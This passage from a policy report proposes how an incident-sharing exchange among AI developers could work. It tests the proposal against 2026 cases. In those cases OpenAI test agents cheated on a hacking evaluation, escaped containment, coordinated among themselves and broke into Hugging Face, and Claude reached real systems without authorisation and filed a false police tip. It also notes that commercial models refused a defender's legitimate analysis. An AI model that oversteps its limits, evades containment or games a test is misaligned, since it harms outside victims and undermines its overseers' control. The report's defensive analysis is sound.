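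Authorities should also publish counts of reported incidents every three months, broken down by type of incident and by how long developers took to report. Because there are so few frontier developers, authorities might have to combine categories to avoid identifying one. They should also tell each developer what they did with its report, because a developer that hears nothing for a year will probably treat the next report as a formality.

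Governments need staff who understand the incident reports they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years. California has assigned incident reporting to an emergency agency and New York to a financial regulator, though New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office. The EU code's drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, with recruitment and pay good enough to attract experts who might otherwise work for the companies they would oversee.

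## Testing the arrangement against real incidents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test for any plan to share warnings, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published what they knew and when. OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment while looking for ways to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

### Who knew what in July 2026

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The "agents" are copies of the models under test.

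| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, and they decide it can continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
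| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from early in the week of 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | Everyone, but not whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data | Both companies, but OpenAI hasn't connected it with its own test |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test | OpenAI's security team |
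| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and reports them | Both companies |

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI reported. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account where the agents had been storing files. OpenAI had found the same account, so the two companies could be fairly sure they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in the next day.

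The best chances to prevent the break-in came before 11 July and were all inside OpenAI. An exchange between companies can't pass on a warning that one team at a company has not yet passed to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the 5 July response did not realise the significance of what another team had seen in late May. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

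OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what it had missed. An alert also has to lead someone to act, and the one on 27 June didn't. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for omitting the employees' reasoning. Without it, other companies can't tell whether the staff on call lacked information, authority or time.

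### What a shared search could have saved

If both companies had belonged to an exchange and Hugging Face had sent its threat indicators to the other members on 16 July, OpenAI would have searched its records for the server name, found that the server was its own, and called Hugging Face that afternoon. The match would have come four days earlier than it did. That is the most time a shared search could have saved, because it assumes Hugging Face had already found the server name by 16 July, which neither company has confirmed.

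OpenAI might have gained the most from those four days. Its tests were still running, and on 19 July agents took control of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. A match on 16 July would have given OpenAI a strong reason to stop the tests before that happened. Hugging Face would have learned sooner who was responsible, which it did not know when it reported the break-in to the police. In updates to its public notice, OpenAI (2026) says the agents also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI could have warned those services earlier too.

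A search on 16 July could not have prevented the break-in, which had ended three days earlier. Hugging Face had removed the intruder and started replacing its credentials without anyone's help.

Of the missed opportunities, the enquiry on 17 July was probably the easiest to take. OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data, as any careful customer would. It apparently didn't ask what traces the attacker had left, or check whether they led back to its own systems. An exchange could require any member that contacts the victim of an attack to ask for the indicators and search its own records for them, including those from research and testing. This would take an analyst perhaps an hour and would usually find nothing.

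An exchange could also have helped Hugging Face investigate. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their filters couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran a downloadable model on its own machines, which a smaller company might not have had the computers or staff to do. Members could agree in advance on how to verify a victim's investigators and give them access to a suitable model within an hour or two. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, but only after the two companies had made the connection.

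### The reports that followed

OpenAI reported one flaw on 6 July and others later to JFrog, the company that makes the service the agents had taken over. The two companies reproduced the flaws and tested the patches together. JFrog's other customers use the same software, so these reports also protected companies that were not involved in the incident.

A flaw report shows a vendor what to repair, but it needn't include the fact that a model under test found the flaw and used it without being asked to. Other developers run similar tests and would have wanted to know that on 6 July, but OpenAI didn't make it public until 21 July.

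Anthropic acted on the news within two days. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company started reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It tried to notify the three victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published the paper on 30 July.

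These victims would probably have waited much longer without OpenAI's disclosure, so it seems to have been worth more than the four days a shared search might have saved. The episode also suggests that Anthropic had not been hiding these incidents, since it didn't know about them until another company's case gave it a reason to look.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering files for outside reviewers, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A member that tells an exchange it has searched and found nothing should therefore say which records it searched and how.

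The lessons also spread beyond AI developers. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which security chiefs from hundreds of companies had reviewed.

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident as well. Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July notice did not include these figures, and outsiders without such access could hardly have worked them out.

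The review could not settle who at OpenAI should have acted earlier. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May and the response from 19 July onwards. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope, and the company could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for the work. It admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting reviewers in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An exchange could reduce this pressure by appointing the reviewers itself and letting them choose the dates.

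### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude acted on real websites during tests and internal work. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

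The Philadelphia police then identified themselves as one of the organizations affected. On 18 July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

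The tip did little harm, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives to question an innocent person or given a grieving family false hope. Eighty-one days is far too long to leave such a tip uncorrected. Fortune doesn't report when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay was spent finding it and how much was spent telling the police.

The police also had little time to prepare for publicity. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that Anthropic gave notice two days before it planned to publish. Police officials met Anthropic's representatives only after learning about the tip, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

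Sharing indicators among AI developers would not have helped in this case. No other developer had the tip, and the police had no reason to search for it. Anthropic first needed to notice what its model had done, and then needed a contact at an organisation that had never dealt with the company. An exchange could help developers find such contacts by keeping a directory of people who can reach hospitals, schools, police forces and small companies. Existing sharing centres could supply many of these contacts, including MS-ISAC for police departments that are still members.

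The notice can be short. The police needed the date, the name of the form and the text Claude had entered. With those details, a clerk could find the tip and mark it as false in a few minutes.

### Five measures to publish

Every three months, an exchange could publish five figures that would show whether cases like these were going better, though members could manipulate all of them.

| Measure | How a member could manipulate it | How to make that harder |
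|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to another party's protection | Record the detection late, or add many easy cases | Let the host set the start date, and publish the slowest cases as well as the median |
| Share of members contributing | Send one trivial report each quarter | Count only reports that another member found useful |
| Share of reports that led to a change | Describe any meeting or policy review as a change | Require a specific action, such as a closed account or a tested patch, and check a sample |
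| Share of warnings that were false alarms | Warn only about certain cases, or leave doubtful ones open | Also publish the threats that members knew about and did not share |
| Time to reach a non-member | Count an email to a general address | Stop the clock when someone able to act confirms receipt |

The first measure depends heavily on the start date. OpenAI warned Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, but the count could start from at least four dates.

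| Start of the clock | Days until the warning |
|---|---|
| Late May, when one team noticed the agents' behaviour | About 55 |
| 27 June, when staff let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled an internal service | 15 |
| 19 July, when the last alert arrived | 1 |

A company choosing for itself would naturally pick the last date. Counting from late May would be harsh, since nobody could have known then that Hugging Face would be the victim. The exchange could publish two figures, one counted from the first sign that a later review considers relevant and one from when the company confirmed the danger. A large gap between them would suggest that the company had trouble recognising its own warning signs. Both periods should end when the warning makes the other party safer. By that standard, OpenAI's report of the two replaced credentials came too late to count.

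With only six members, a percentage can mislead, because one more contributor would raise the share of members contributing by 17 points. The exchange should publish the counts as well, and note when a member searched and found nothing to report.

For the third measure, the recipient should say what changed, because the sender has an interest in exaggerating the effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting Anthropic's July investigation and showing that the company needed to strengthen its test environments. Some outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic also began asking them to check their environments beforehand and monitor each test as it runs. An exchange could count that request as a change and ask six months later whether the testers were complying.

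A low rate of false alarms can mean that real threats are going unreported. Suppose a developer sends 100 warnings in a year and 40 turn out to be real, a false alarm rate of 60%. The next year it faces the same threats but sends only its ten most certain warnings, nine of which are real. The rate falls to 10%, but the developer has failed to report 31 real threats. Members should accept many false alarms when a warning takes ten minutes to check, and fewer when responding to it means shutting down a customer's account.

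The last measure would have been at most 81 days in Philadelphia. For two of the victims Anthropic found in July, it was about three days. The exchange should separately list the people it has failed to reach, since leaving them out would make the average look better.

### A drill

Real incidents are too rare and varied to test an exchange every quarter, so members should also run drills, as banks already do through their sharing centre. The drill uses invented evidence and combines the difficulties of the two cases. Only the host, an outside team of assessors and one senior person at each participating company know the date in advance.

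1. **Preparation.** The assessors put a made-up server name in one AI developer's research records. They also give a different team at that developer a note, dated a month earlier, describing odd behaviour by a model. A city water department outside the exchange agrees to take part.
2. **Saturday, 9:00.** A small software company playing the victim reports a break-in to the host. It supplies the server name and a network address that belongs to an innocent customer of a second developer.
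3. **The search.** The host sends both indicators to all members. The first developer has to find the server name and work out which test it came from.
4. **The decision.** The developer's staff must decide whether to pause the test. The assessors record whether the earlier note reaches the person deciding.
5. **The outsider.** The test records show that the model also sent a false repair request to the water department. The developer has to get a named person there to confirm that they have cancelled it.
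6. **The decoy.** The second developer has to investigate the innocent customer without blocking the account.
7. **Two weeks later.** Each company tells the assessors what it has changed, and they check.

Reasonable targets for a first drill might be four hours to find the server name, an hour to pause the test and a day to reach the water department. OpenAI has set stricter goals for some of these steps. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, a Sunday, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the tests. A weekend drill would show whether staff can meet the new goals when fewer people are at work.

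Staff need a way to confirm with the host that a message belongs to the drill, or a real attacker could exploit the confusion. Nobody should cut off real customers or send anything to an emergency service during a drill. Companies will rehearse for a drill they can predict, so the assessors should change the scenario each time and run some drills without telling the senior contacts the date. They should publish the times and failures without naming the companies, then repeat any failed step within three months.

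### Signs that an exchange is failing

If members of an exchange keep learning about one another's incidents from blog posts, that is a fairly clear sign that the exchange is failing, even if it publishes good figures. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a public notice, which was understandable because the two companies had no shared channel for such warnings. If the same thing happened between two members of an exchange, they would have to question whether membership was worth the fee.

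It would also be worrying if members spent a year reporting on fraudsters and foreign hackers but never on a model misbehaving in a test. Such failures happened at more than one company in the summer of 2026, so their absence would suggest that members were withholding them. The host should be suspicious too if outside reviewers repeatedly find incidents in records that a member has already searched. Anthropic's first search also missed an incident, but the company found that one itself and then searched far more widely.

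Some signs of failure appear in how people use the exchange. Analysts stop asking questions because nobody answers them. Companies send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. Warnings arrive only a day or two before the sender publishes the same information, which leaves recipients too little time to protect themselves. A member suffers the same kind of failure that another member had months earlier, even though it received a report about the earlier failure and filed it without acting on it.

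Members should decide at the start what they will do if these signs appear, because agreeing later will be awkward. They might commit to replacing the host if two drills in a row fail to reach the outside victim, or if a year passes with no report leading to a tested change. A weak exchange that stays open can do harm, since companies and officials may assume somebody has already sent the warning.
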